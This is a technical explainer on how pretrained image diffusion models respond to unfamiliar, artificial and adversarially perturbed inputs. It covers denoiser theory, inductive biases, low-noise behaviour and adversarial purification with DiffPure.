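# How pretrained image generators respond to adversarial, artificial and unfamiliar inputs

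## How image generators work and what counts as an unfamiliar input

An image generator is a neural network, or a small set of networks, that produces new pictures resembling those in a training collection. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the training pictures as samples from an unknown probability distribution. Training adjusts the network until the pictures it produces follow a similar distribution. A pretrained generator has finished training, and its weights no longer change.

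A generator normally starts from random noise and, often, a written prompt. The same frozen network can also process a photograph, a plain grey square, or a photograph altered to make the network fail, because it accepts any array of numbers of the right size. The training pictures are only a tiny fraction of the possible arrays. How strongly a generator reacts to other arrays depends on which part of it receives the input and on what is measured. Two measurements of the same reaction can lead to opposite conclusions.

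### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, and it makes new pictures by doing so many times over. Training requires noisy pictures with known clean versions, which are easy to manufacture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescaled pixel values from the usual 0–255 to the range −1 to 1 and mixed each picture x₀ with noise by the formula

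xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is an array of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each pixel value, and t is a step number between 1 and 1000. The coefficient ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. On their schedule it ends at about 0.00004, which leaves the picture at 0.6 per cent of its original contrast, buried in noise.

One round of training draws a picture, a step number and a noise array at random, mixes them, and feeds the mixture and the step number to the network. The network outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

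L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where E stands for the average over pictures, steps and noise arrays. Every input that the network receives during training is therefore a training picture plus Gaussian noise of a stated strength.

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler convention. It leaves the picture at full contrast and adds noise of standard deviation σ, called the noise level, so that x = x₀ + σε. Dividing the formula of Ho and colleagues by √ᾱₜ gives the same form, with σ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ). In the paper's models, σ runs from 0.002 to 80, for pixel data with a standard deviation of 0.5. The denoiser, D(x; σ), takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean picture. A network that estimates the noise as ε̂ is also a denoiser, since D = x − σε̂.

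The denoiser with the smallest possible squared error outputs the mean of all the clean pictures that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is given x. This mean is sharp at low noise levels, where only one picture is probable, and blurry at high noise levels, where thousands are plausible. Karras and colleagues computed this ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels square, and found that its output moved towards the mean of the whole collection as the noise rose.

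### The score and Tweedie's formula

The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, written ∇ log p(x; σ). It is an array of the same shape as the picture, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the density fastest. Tweedie's formula ties it to the denoiser:

D(x; σ) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x; σ)

The proof starts from the density of noisy images, which is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean picture x₀. Differentiating a bump multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ². Dividing the summed derivatives by the total density gives the average of (x₀ − x)/σ² over clean pictures, weighted by how likely each is given x, and that average is (D − x)/σ². The denoised estimate D is therefore x plus σ² times the slope of the log-density, so a network trained only to minimise squared error also gives an estimate of that slope, without anyone having to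 compute the density.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so p(x; σ) is above zero for every array x, and the ideal denoiser has a definite output even for a picture of coloured disks. The actual network only approximates that ideal, and the optimiser fitted it on the noisy images that came up in training. Lai and colleagues warn that score estimates can be inaccurate in low-density regions, where samples are scarce. So when a denoiser responds oddly to an unfamiliar picture, the ideal denoiser might respond the same way, or the network might have extrapolated badly.

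Whether an input is familiar also depends on the noise level σ given to the denoiser. Pure noise with standard deviation 80 is a familiar input when σ = 80 but a very unfamiliar one when σ = 0.002. A clean photograph is also very unfamiliar when σ = 80.

### From noise to a picture

To make a picture, the sampling loop of Ho and colleagues starts from pure noise and counts t down from 1000 to 1, applying at each step

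xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + sₜ z

Here βₜ is the share of noise variance that step t added during noising, z is a fresh noise array and sₜ is its strength. Each pass of the loop subtracts part of the estimated noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little new noise.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated this loop as an approximation to a continuous random process and derived a companion equation without randomness, the probability flow equation. In the notation of Karras and colleagues it reads

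dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ

The simplest way to solve the equation is in small steps. Each step lowers the noise level from σ to σ′ and replaces the image x with D + (σ′/σ)(x − D), where D is the current denoised estimate, so halving the noise level moves the image halfway to D. The only randomness is in the starting noise. The equation can also be solved in reverse, starting from a real photograph and raising σ, to find the noise array from which the sampler would regenerate that photograph.

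The flow equation needs far fewer steps. Karras and colleagues used 35 network evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image, and *Generative Models* (2026) gives a reduction from 1000 steps to 10 as an example. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg point out in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) that the random and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution of pictures with a perfect score, but not with a learned one. The difference could matter for disturbed inputs, because the random sampler's fresh noise corrects errors from earlier steps. But Karras and colleagues found that too much adding and removing of noise gradually wipes out detail, and that colours drift towards oversaturation at very low and very high noise levels. Their best-trained model did better on CIFAR-10 with no fresh noise at all, though some still helped on the more varied ImageNet collection.

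### Latent diffusion models, normalizing flows and GANs

The models described so far work directly on pixels and are called pixel-space models. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued that this takes too much computation, because most bits in a digital image describe detail that no viewer notices, yet a pixel-space model processes all of it at every step. They trained their latent diffusion model in two stages. First they trained an encoder, which shrinks a picture to a smaller array (the latent code), together with a decoder that turns the code back into pixels. Then they trained an ordinary diffusion model on the codes, with the same noise-estimation loss. If the encoder reduces height and width by a factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a code 64 units square. Rombach and colleagues tried factors from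 1, which is a pixel-space model, to 32.

A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoiser incorporate those vectors into its calculations at every step. Among text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, whereas DeepFloyd IF works on pixels. This difference matters when an input image has been altered, because a latent model first passes the image through an image encoder, which can enlarge a small change to the pixels before any noise covers it.

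A normalizing flow is an image generator built from an invertible network, which maps each picture to a noise array of the same size and back. Because the map is invertible, the exact density of any picture can be computed from the density of its noise array and a correction for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around the picture. Lai and colleagues note that invertibility restricts the architecture and that flows are hard to scale to large images.

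A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into a picture in a single pass, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is real or generated. GANs can produce excellent pictures, but they don't define an explicit probability density, so they provide no direct way to calculate a picture's likelihood.

### Where an input can enter

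In a normal run, as described in *A-STAR* (2023), a text-to-image generator encodes the prompt, draws a random latent array, denoises it step by step and decodes the result. Editing tools and likelihood calculations also take a supplied picture, which brings the number of places where something unusual can enter to four.

- The image. An editing tool adds a moderate amount of noise to a supplied picture and starts the sampling loop from there, instead of from pure noise. Purification uses the same procedure to scrub an adversarial perturbation out of a picture before a classifier receives it.
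- The latent code. The denoiser of a latent diffusion model works on codes only, so a strange picture affects it through whatever code the encoder produces. Someone with access to the model can also change the code directly.
- The starting noise. The sampler normally draws it from a Gaussian distribution, but the software will accept a constant array or a pattern in its place.
- The prompt. An invented word passes through the text encoder like any other string and comes out as vectors, which the cross-attention layers then use.

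### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is one that the process behind the training data would almost never produce. Such inputs fall into three groups, based on how they are made.

Foreign natural images are real photographs of kinds of subjects that are absent from a model's training data. Karras and colleagues trained one model on human faces and a separate one on animals. A photograph of a dog is foreign to the face model but not to the animal model, so whether an image is unfamiliar depends on the model.

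Artificial inputs are images produced by a rule rather than a camera. The simplest example is a square of uniform grey. Other examples are noise, disks, stripes and photographs with shuffled pixels.

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, optimised to make a model fail. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) describes how an artist can add a faint computed pattern to a picture before publishing it, so that anyone who tries to imitate or edit the picture with a latent diffusion model gets chaotic results.

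These categories overlap somewhat. In *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) used an optimiser to search for high-likelihood images, limited only by the valid pixel range. It produced monochrome pictures, so an adversarial method had generated an artificial input. A perturbation, by contrast, stays close to a particular starting picture.

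### Projected gradient ascent and the perturbation budget

The usual way to find an adversarial perturbation is projected gradient ascent, which the literature mostly calls projected gradient descent, or PGD, whichever way the loss is moving. The attacker first chooses a loss that is large when the model fails. For a diffusion model this can be its own training loss, the error in the noise estimate, averaged over random steps and noise arrays. The weights stay fixed and the pixels become the thing to adjust. Each round applies

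xᵏ⁺¹ = P[ xᵏ + η · sign ∇L(xᵏ) ]

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step η. The projection P then pulls back any value that has moved beyond the permitted distance from the original picture. If the attack works, repeating these steps produces a picture that looks almost like the original but scores much worse. The attacker needs the model's gradients, which in practice means having its weights.

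The permitted distance is called the perturbation budget. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) defines it as the largest change an attacker can make to any pixel value in any colour channel. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 levels up or down, about 3 per cent of the range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used a budget of 8 when training classifiers on CIFAR-10, and Xue and Chen tested diffusion models at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

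The budget limits the change to each value but not the total change. A colour picture 512 pixels square contains 786,432 values, and the attacker may change every one of them by the full amount. Some studies limit the overall length of the change instead, and those budgets are not comparable with per-value ones. Budgets also depend on the scale of the values. A budget of 8/255 on a 0 to 1 range becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, on the −1 to 1 range that diffusion models commonly use. Arvinte and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs within a limit of 0.06 on that range, which is nearly equivalent to the 8/255 budget.

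### Three measures of response

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes. If δ is the change to the input, the sensitivity of a denoiser is

‖D(x + δ; σ) − D(x; σ)‖ / ‖δ‖

The disturbance shrinks if this ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For a complete purifier, the same ratio is called the compression rate. For the ideal denoiser, the effect of a small disturbance can be calculated exactly. An extension of Tweedie's formula given by Lai and colleagues implies that the matrix of derivatives of D equals the covariance of the possible clean pictures, given x, divided by σ². A small disturbance therefore survives to the extent that the plausible clean pictures differ from one another along its direction, and the denoiser removes it if they don't differ in that direction at all.

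Correction is how far the model moves the input towards its training data. For one denoising step, its size is ‖D(x; σ) − x‖, which by Tweedie's formula is σ² times the length of the score. A complete run of the sampler can change the input a lot and still produce an image unlike any training picture, so one also has to check whether the output resembles the training data.

Correction and sensitivity appear side by side in Stein's unbiased risk estimator, a formula that estimates a denoiser's squared error without access to the clean picture. As Lai and colleagues present it, for an image with d pixel values,

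estimated error = ‖D(x) − x‖² + 2σ² ∇·D(x) − dσ²

The first term is the squared correction. The second contains the divergence ∇·D, which adds up how much each output value changes with the corresponding input value.

Likelihood is the probability density that the model assigns to an image. For a diffusion model, one can calculate it from the probability flow equation. Arvinte and colleagues run the equation from the image to pure noise, track how much it expands or contracts the space around the image, and add the log-density of the final noise array. They then divide the total by the number of pixel values. One CIFAR-10 test photograph scored 2.33, and 3.49 after a perturbation within the 0.06 limit. These logarithms can be above zero because they are of densities, not probabilities. Other papers flip the sign and count in bits, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Song and colleagues,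 for example, report 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. A high likelihood doesn't prove that an image resembles the training data, since Karczewski and colleagues found blurry and cartoon-like images with higher likelihoods than anything the ordinary sampler returns.

A single-pixel example shows how measures of correction and sensitivity can differ. Suppose that the pixel's value follows a normal distribution across the training collection, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and that the noise level is 0.5. The ideal denoiser then multiplies its input by 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.038. An input of 1.0 comes out as 0.038, so the correction removes 96 per cent of the deviation. Raising the input to 1.1 raises the output to 0.042, so only 0.004 of the 0.1 disturbance remains. The response is therefore strong when measured by correction but weak when measured by sensitivity. Both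 descriptions are correct, and in this example the fraction of the deviation removed and the fraction of the disturbance that remains always add up to one.

Likelihood and the correction both depend on the input, while the sensitivity is 0.038 everywhere. Among clean values, 0 has the highest density, and 1.0, ten standard deviations away, has a log-density lower by 50. The correction is zero when the input is 0. Whole pictures are more complicated because they vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others, so the same denoiser can leave one disturbance almost intact and remove another of equal size.

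## What a denoiser does with patterns it was not trained on

A denoiser keeps some components of an unfamiliar picture almost intact and erases others. Even a picture that resembles nothing in the training data can consist mostly of components that the denoiser keeps. In the simplest case, Gaussian data, an exact formula gives the fraction of each component that remains.

### Gaussian data

A Gaussian distribution of pictures has a mean picture μ and a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space, the principal components, along which pictures vary independently. Each direction has its own variance λ. One direction might be overall brightness, another a light top with a dark bottom, and many more are combinations of fine detail. The best denoiser splits the noisy picture's deviation from μ into these components, multiplies each by

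λ / (λ + σ²)

and adds the results back to μ. Along each direction the noisy pictures have variance λ + σ², so the factor is the share of that variance that comes from the pictures rather than from the noise.

When σ = 0.5, σ² is 0.25, and the denoiser keeps 4/4.25, or 94 per cent, of the deviation along a direction with variance 4. It keeps under 4 per cent along a direction with variance 0.01, as in the single-pixel example above. The score along each direction is minus the deviation divided by λ + σ², where λ is the variance along that direction.

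| Variance of the direction | Kept by one denoising step | Kept by a full deterministic run | Score at a deviation of 1 | Score at a deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 97% | −0.24 | −2.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 20% | −3.8 | −38 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −4 | −40 |

The score grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, and it is largest in the directions where the denoiser preserves the least of a deviation. Along the direction with variance 0.01, a deviation of 10 produces a score of 38 and a correction of 9.6, which leaves only 0.38 in the output. Because the denoiser removes a fixed share of the deviation, a strong enough pattern still appears in the output. A deviation of 26 along the same direction leaves 1.0.

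*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) solves the probability flow equation exactly for Gaussian data. If the sampler starts at noise level σ and the data have variance λ in the direction of a deviation, the share of the deviation that remains after a full run is the square root of λ/(λ + σ²). This is more than a single denoising step keeps, because the sampler moves only part of the way at each step and the denoiser removes less of the deviation as the noise level falls. A deviation disappears completely only if the data have zero variance in its direction.

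Wang and Vastola also point out that natural pictures vary far more in their coarse structure than in their fine detail. A flat colour differs from the mean picture almost entirely in coarse structure, so a Gaussian denoiser would keep most of it, but it would erase a checkerboard of single pixels. Neither pattern occurs in a collection of photographs. How much of a pattern a Gaussian denoiser keeps depends on how much the training pictures vary along the directions that make up the pattern, so it can keep most of a pattern that is unlike any training picture.

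### Why noise hides small differences

Adding noise before denoising hides small changes to a picture, and the reason doesn't depend on the denoiser. Take two pictures a and b that are a distance d apart, where d is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. Noise of standard deviation σ turns each picture into a Gaussian cloud of possible noisy pictures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how clearly a noisy picture x made from a reveals its origin. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two clouds' densities at x, and for Gaussian clouds that logarithm is

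(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2σ²)

Substituting x = a + σε gives d² plus a term proportional to the noise ε, all divided by 2σ². The noise term averages to zero, so the divergence is d²/(2σ²). Doubling the noise level σ cuts the divergence to a quarter.

Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance between the original and altered pictures is 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74. The divergence is then 1.51 at σ = 1 and 0.06 at σ = 5. (On the −1 to 1 scale, these noise levels are σ = 2 and σ = 10.) An observer who had both noise-free pictures and used the best possible test could tell which picture a noisy one came from 81 per cent of the time at σ = 1 and 57 per cent at σ = 5, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

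No processing of the noisy picture can raise those percentages, so they also limit what anyone can learn from the output of any denoiser, good or bad. But the limit assumes that the noise array is fresh and unknown to the observer. Adding the same array to both pictures leaves the difference between them unchanged, and the denoiser may then shrink or enlarge that difference.

Different photographs lie much further apart, so they stay distinguishable at noise levels that hide a small perturbation. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a related quantity, exp(−d²/(8σ²)), which is 1 for identical clouds and near 0 for clouds that barely overlap. For the 8/255 change, it is 0.69 at σ = 1 and 0.985 at σ = 5. For the latent codes of ImageNet photographs, the largest overlap between any two pictures was nearly zero until the noise level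 reached about 4. Purification depends on a perturbation being hidden at a lower noise level than the picture itself.

### The ideal denoiser and the trained network

The shrinkage factors are exact for Gaussian data, and the limit on distinguishing two noisy pictures holds for every denoiser. Photographs aren't Gaussian, and for them even the ideal denoiser depends on which distribution one has in mind. If the N training pictures y₁ to y_N make up the whole distribution, the ideal output is a weighted average of them:

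D(x; σ) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / (2σ²))

At low noise, nearly all the weight falls on the training picture closest to x. Given a picture of a disk, an ideal face denoiser of this kind would return the training face with the most similar pixel values. A sampler built on it could produce only training pictures. The alternative is the ideal denoiser for the distribution of all face photographs, but nobody can write that denoiser down.

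*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes the weighted average as a poor approximation to real denoisers, and notes that independent networks agree closely with one another, even after training on separate parts of the same collection. So the training pictures alone don't determine the networks' consistent response.

At high noise, a Gaussian formula captures most of that response. Wang and Vastola took three networks that Karras and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, on faces and on animals, and compared each network's score with the score of a Gaussian having the same mean and covariance as the training pictures. Above a noise level of σ = 1.08, the Gaussian score accounted for more than 99 per cent of the network's score, by squared size. Their mathematical argument guarantees a close match only when σ is much larger than the overall spread of the collection, which for CIFAR-10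 is about 28 if every pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.5. They measured the agreement at much lower noise but have no general proof of it.

The result is relevant to unfamiliar pictures because the test inputs were pure noise of standard deviation σ, with no photograph underneath. At low σ such an input is an almost uniform grey square, unlike the noisy photographs used in training. The Gaussian score fitted the networks less well on these inputs, but it still fitted better than the exact score of the training set on all three collections. So the networks didn't simply pull a faintly noisy grey square towards the nearest training picture.

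Song, Kim and colleagues explain geometrically why training leaves the network's response to so many inputs undetermined. At noise level σ, the noise added to a picture with n values almost always has a length close to σ√n. The training inputs therefore lie in thin shells of that radius around the training pictures, and the network receives almost no training outside them. An input lies in one of these shells if its distance from a training picture, divided by σ√n, is close to 1.

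Adding noise makes an unfamiliar picture more like the network's training inputs, and the same ratio measures this effect. Suppose the picture's values differ from those of the nearest training picture by a root mean square of 0.5. After noising, the ratio for that training picture is typically √(1 + (0.5/σ)²). At σ = 0.1 the ratio is 5.1, which puts the noised picture far outside the shell. At σ = 5 it is 1.005, and this 0.5% excess is smaller than the normal variation in the length of the noise for a CIFAR-10 picture. The network was therefore trained on similar inputs at high noise but must extrapolate at low noise.

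A denoiser can extrapolate without failing, since even a new photograph of a familiar subject lies outside the shells at low noise. Song, Kim and colleagues tested latent diffusion models of four sizes on ImageNet. The larger models matched the exact training-set score more closely inside the shells but departed further from it along ordinary sampling paths, which soon leave the shells. In another experiment, they computed the target score from a small set of pictures but trained the network to match it on noisy versions of a much larger set. The network then reproduced the small set instead of making new pictures. Its ability to make new pictures had depended on not being trained to match the exact score on unfamiliar inputs.

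### Built-in preferences for contours and smooth regions

If the training pictures don't fix the response, the architecture and training procedure must help shape it. Researchers call the preferences these build into a network its inductive bias. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) studied this bias by training convolutional denoisers, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces produced nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise. When trained on only 100 faces each, the networks reproduced their own training pictures instead.

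To find out what the networks kept, Kadkhodaie and colleagues calculated the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The networks have no additive constants, so multiplying the input by this matrix gives exactly the output. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns that the denoiser scales without mixing them, and each eigenvalue is the share of its pattern that the denoiser keeps, like λ/(λ + σ²) in the Gaussian case. Here, though, both the patterns and the shares change with the input.

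For a noisy face, the patterns that survived best were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions. Finer waves survived less. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, because the waves (the harmonics) follow the shapes in the particular picture. A denoiser can therefore keep a strong edge while removing random detail of the same size. A fixed Gaussian formula couldn't do this for edges in arbitrary places.

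Tests on faces alone can't show whether this basis comes from the data or from the network. The researchers therefore trained new networks on artificial pictures whose best possible denoising result is known mathematically. One set contained smoothly shaded regions separated by smooth contours. For these pictures, a basis of waves that follow the contours is known to be nearly optimal, and the lowest achievable squared error is proportional to σ^(2α/(α+1)), where σ is the noise level and α measures the smoothness. With α = 4, halving the noise level cuts this error by a factor of about three. The networks' error closely followed the predicted rates, and their basis was made of waves that follow the contours, as expected.

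On images of disks, by contrast, the network's bias toward certain patterns made it less accurate. The images varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only the five corresponding patterns, for a total squared error of 5σ². The network kept these five patterns, but also waves along the rim and across the background, and it kept more of these waves as the noise fell. A network trained on a single face at varying brightness also kept extra patterns, although only one was needed.

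In the shuffled-face test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed the spatial structure by shuffling the pixels of all 100,000 faces in the same random way. An ideal denoiser would do just as well as before, because it could undo the shuffle, denoise the face and shuffle it again. The trained network did much worse. When the researchers put the pixels of its basis patterns back in their original order, they found waves that followed the face, but these were noisier and less well aligned than the ordinary network's. Training had recovered part of the hidden structure, even though the network is biased towards patterns that join neighbouring pixels.

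These networks had all been trained on the unusual images they later processed, so the tests show the networks' biases but not how a denoiser trained only on faces would respond to a disk. Those biases suggest that it would preserve a smooth disk with a clean edge relatively well, since the networks are biased towards edges and smooth regions even where this doesn't help, and that it would treat shuffled pixels largely as noise.

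### Patches as the unit of familiarity

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, turned similar preferences into a formula that predicts individual pictures. They asked what the best denoiser would be under two restrictions. Each output pixel may depend only on a small patch of the input around it (locality), and the same rule must apply at every position (translation equivariance). The answer replaces whole training pictures with patches of them:

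D(x; σ) at pixel p = Σ w_q · c(q), with w_q proportional to exp(−‖x_p − q‖² / (2σ²))

Here x_p is the patch of the noisy picture around pixel p, q runs over all training patches of that size, and c(q) is the value at the centre of q. As the noise approaches zero, each pixel takes the value at the centre of the training patch closest to x_p. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the sampler converges, every pixel in the final picture matches its closest training patch in this way. The picture is then a mosaic whose parts can come from different training pictures.

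Their smallest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches 3 pixels wide. A mosaic is then any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. Counting pixels shows which unseen patterns this rule allows:

- Along a straight border between a black half and a white half, each pixel matches 6 of the 9 pixels in its patch, so the border survives.
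- A black line one pixel wide on white matches only 3 of 9 and disappears, while a line two pixels wide survives.
- The corner pixel of a large black rectangle matches 4 of 9, so the corner gets cut off.
- A checkerboard of single pixels survives, since each pixel matches 5 of 9.

The checkerboard is as different from the two training pictures as a black-and-white image can be, but a low-noise denoiser of this kind would return it unchanged. The Gaussian denoiser for the same two pictures would erase it, because those pictures vary only in overall brightness. In the patch theory, a low-noise denoiser leaves an image unchanged if each neighbourhood lies closest to a training patch with a matching centre. It can therefore preserve a picture made entirely of familiar patches even if their overall arrangement makes no sense.

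Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with trained convolutional networks by giving both the same starting noise. They measured the patch size the networks used at each noise level and found that it shrank from most of the picture to less than about 5 pixels towards the end of sampling. With patch size as the only adjustment, and with the best architecture for each collection, the formula accounted for 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in pixel values in the median picture. It also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because distant parts of the picture are determined separately once the patches are small. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reports that patch-based denoisers approximate networks with lower error than earlier methods.

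The match was weaker for a network with self-attention, layers that let distant parts of a picture influence each other. On CIFAR-10 the formula accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in that network's outputs, against 48 per cent for the weighted average of whole training pictures. For one convolutional network trained on faces, the theory fitted better when each patch had to come from the same place in a training picture, so an eye at the bottom of a picture might be unfamiliar to that network. All these comparisons began with ordinary Gaussian noise, so they didn't directly test the formula's predictions for checkerboards and other foreign patterns.

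Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from correlations between pixels in the training pictures and not from convolution. Their main evidence is that the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, relies on similar neighbourhoods even though it has no convolutional layers. This filter is the same as the Gaussian shrinkage formula. A survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), also reports their findings that the neighbourhoods are local for natural images but spread widely for aligned faces, and that imperceptible edits to the training pictures change the neighbourhoods a network learns. According to the survey, the most accurate formula so far combines these data-derived neighbourhoods with Kamb and Ganguli's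 patch theory.

The shuffled faces are evidence against explaining a denoiser's behaviour by its training data alone. Shuffling moves the correlations to distant pixels without destroying them, and a denoiser shaped only by the data would learn to use them at that distance. The network of Kadkhodaie and colleagues didn't fully do this, even though its output pixels could draw on the whole picture. In ordinary photographs, the correlations and the architecture both favour nearby pixels, so their effects are hard to separate. Pixel correlations also miss some of the structure in pictures. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) treats the width of the Wiener filter as roughly the minimum range a good denoiser needs, and notes that real pictures contain more complex dependencies over longer distances.

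A denoiser can also impose a large-scale arrangement familiar from training, even when it doesn't fit the input. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives an example in which a face model fills the missing part of a cat photograph with a human face.

### Very low noise

Separately trained networks no longer agree closely when the input contains very little noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with two separate sets of 100,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in greyscale and 80 pixels square. They added a chosen amount of noise to 200 pictures, rather than starting from pure noise, and ran both denoisers on the same noisy versions. At σ = 1 the two networks moved the pictures in nearly the same direction. At σ = 0.001 the cosine similarity between their directions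 was only 0.55, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The learned score therefore still varied locally with the choice of training pictures, even though the networks' large-scale behaviour had converged.

They also checked whether denoising brought a picture closer to its clean original. A network trained on 100,000 faces did so when the noise was substantial. At σ = 0.05 the improvement was minimal, and below that the network's output was further from the original than the noisy input was. Results were similar for training pictures and new pictures, so memorisation doesn't explain this. A network trained on only 100 faces restored slightly noisy versions of those faces almost perfectly but moved new ones even further from their originals.

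Pavlova and Wei tested a network trained on only 10 faces by adding noise of σ = 0.1 to a new face and denoising it, then repeating both steps on the output. The first output was far from the original face, but the second was close to the first. They concluded that the network had moved the new face to one of its training faces, which then acted as a stable resting point. An ideal denoiser for a finite training set behaves similarly. They didn't find such resting points in the network trained on 100,000 faces.

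The drift looks like an error in the network rather than a property of ideal denoising. Applied once, an ideal denoiser can't increase the average squared distance from the clean picture, because it could always return the input unchanged. The experiment used many partial steps, which makes the comparison less exact. The training procedure may also have contributed. Kadkhodaie and colleagues, whose design Pavlova and Wei followed, drew noise levels between 0 and 1 and noted that this gives little emphasis to small ones. Networks trained with an objective that targets the score directly still diverged at low noise, but less sharply.

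Pavlova and Wei then used artificial two-dimensional data, for which they could calculate the true score. Even when trained on 100,000 points arranged in a spiral, all their networks moved points straight towards the centre instead of along the curve. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes the learned score as erratic between training examples at the lowest noise levels.

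Two recent proofs give more favourable results, assuming that the data lie exactly on a thin surface in pixel space, the idealised image manifold. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that at low noise even a coarsely learned score contains a good estimate of the projection onto that surface. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves that sampling can end exactly on the surface even when the score has a large relative error, although the samples may be wrongly distributed along it. Near the surface, the pull towards it grows without limit as the noise falls, so it can outweigh errors that stay in proportion to the true score. The drift that Pavlova and Wei measured casts doubt on whether the errors of trained networks stay in proportion at the lowest noise levels.

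These noise levels matter because adversarial perturbations are similar in size. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, a change of 8/255 in every value has about the same L2 norm as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.031, a level too low for the face denoisers to help. An adversarial pattern isn't Gaussian noise, so a network might remove more or less of it than this comparison suggests. Adding stronger noise first would move the picture into the range where the denoisers work well, but it would also destroy some of the picture's detail.

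## How diffusion models react to small adversarial changes

Adversarial purification deliberately mixes noise into a suspect picture, denoises the mixture and passes the result to an ordinary image classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built the best-known purifier, DiffPure, from a pretrained diffusion model. It protects an existing classifier, and neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs training on adversarial pictures.

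### Two accounts of why purification works

DiffPure adds noise to the attacked picture with the noising formula of Ho and colleagues, then runs the random sampler from that point back to a noise-free picture. The time t* sets the amount of noise, from 0 (none) to 1 (pure noise). The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is t* = 0.1, where the coefficient ᾱ in the formula is about 0.90. Relative to the picture, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, more than five times the common attack budget of 8/255. t* has to be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the subject of the picture.

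According to one early account, purification returns the attacked picture to the clean original. Nie and colleagues showed attacked faces whose purified versions, they wrote, "match the clean images". If f is the purifier, x₀ the clean picture and η the perturbation, this account implies that

‖f(x₀ + η) − x₀‖ ≤ ‖η‖

so the purified picture should be at least as close to the original as the attacked one was.

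The other account compares whole distributions of images. Nie and colleagues proved that as more noise is added to clean and adversarial images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions falls. They concluded that the noise washes out the adversarial perturbations and that the denoiser then produces images distributed much like clean ones.

The proof gives the direction of this change but not its size. At t* = 0.1, an observer who had both a clean picture and a typical 8/255 attack on it could still tell, more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which one a noisy copy came from. The noise alone therefore doesn't hide the perturbation, and the denoiser has to remove or shrink it.

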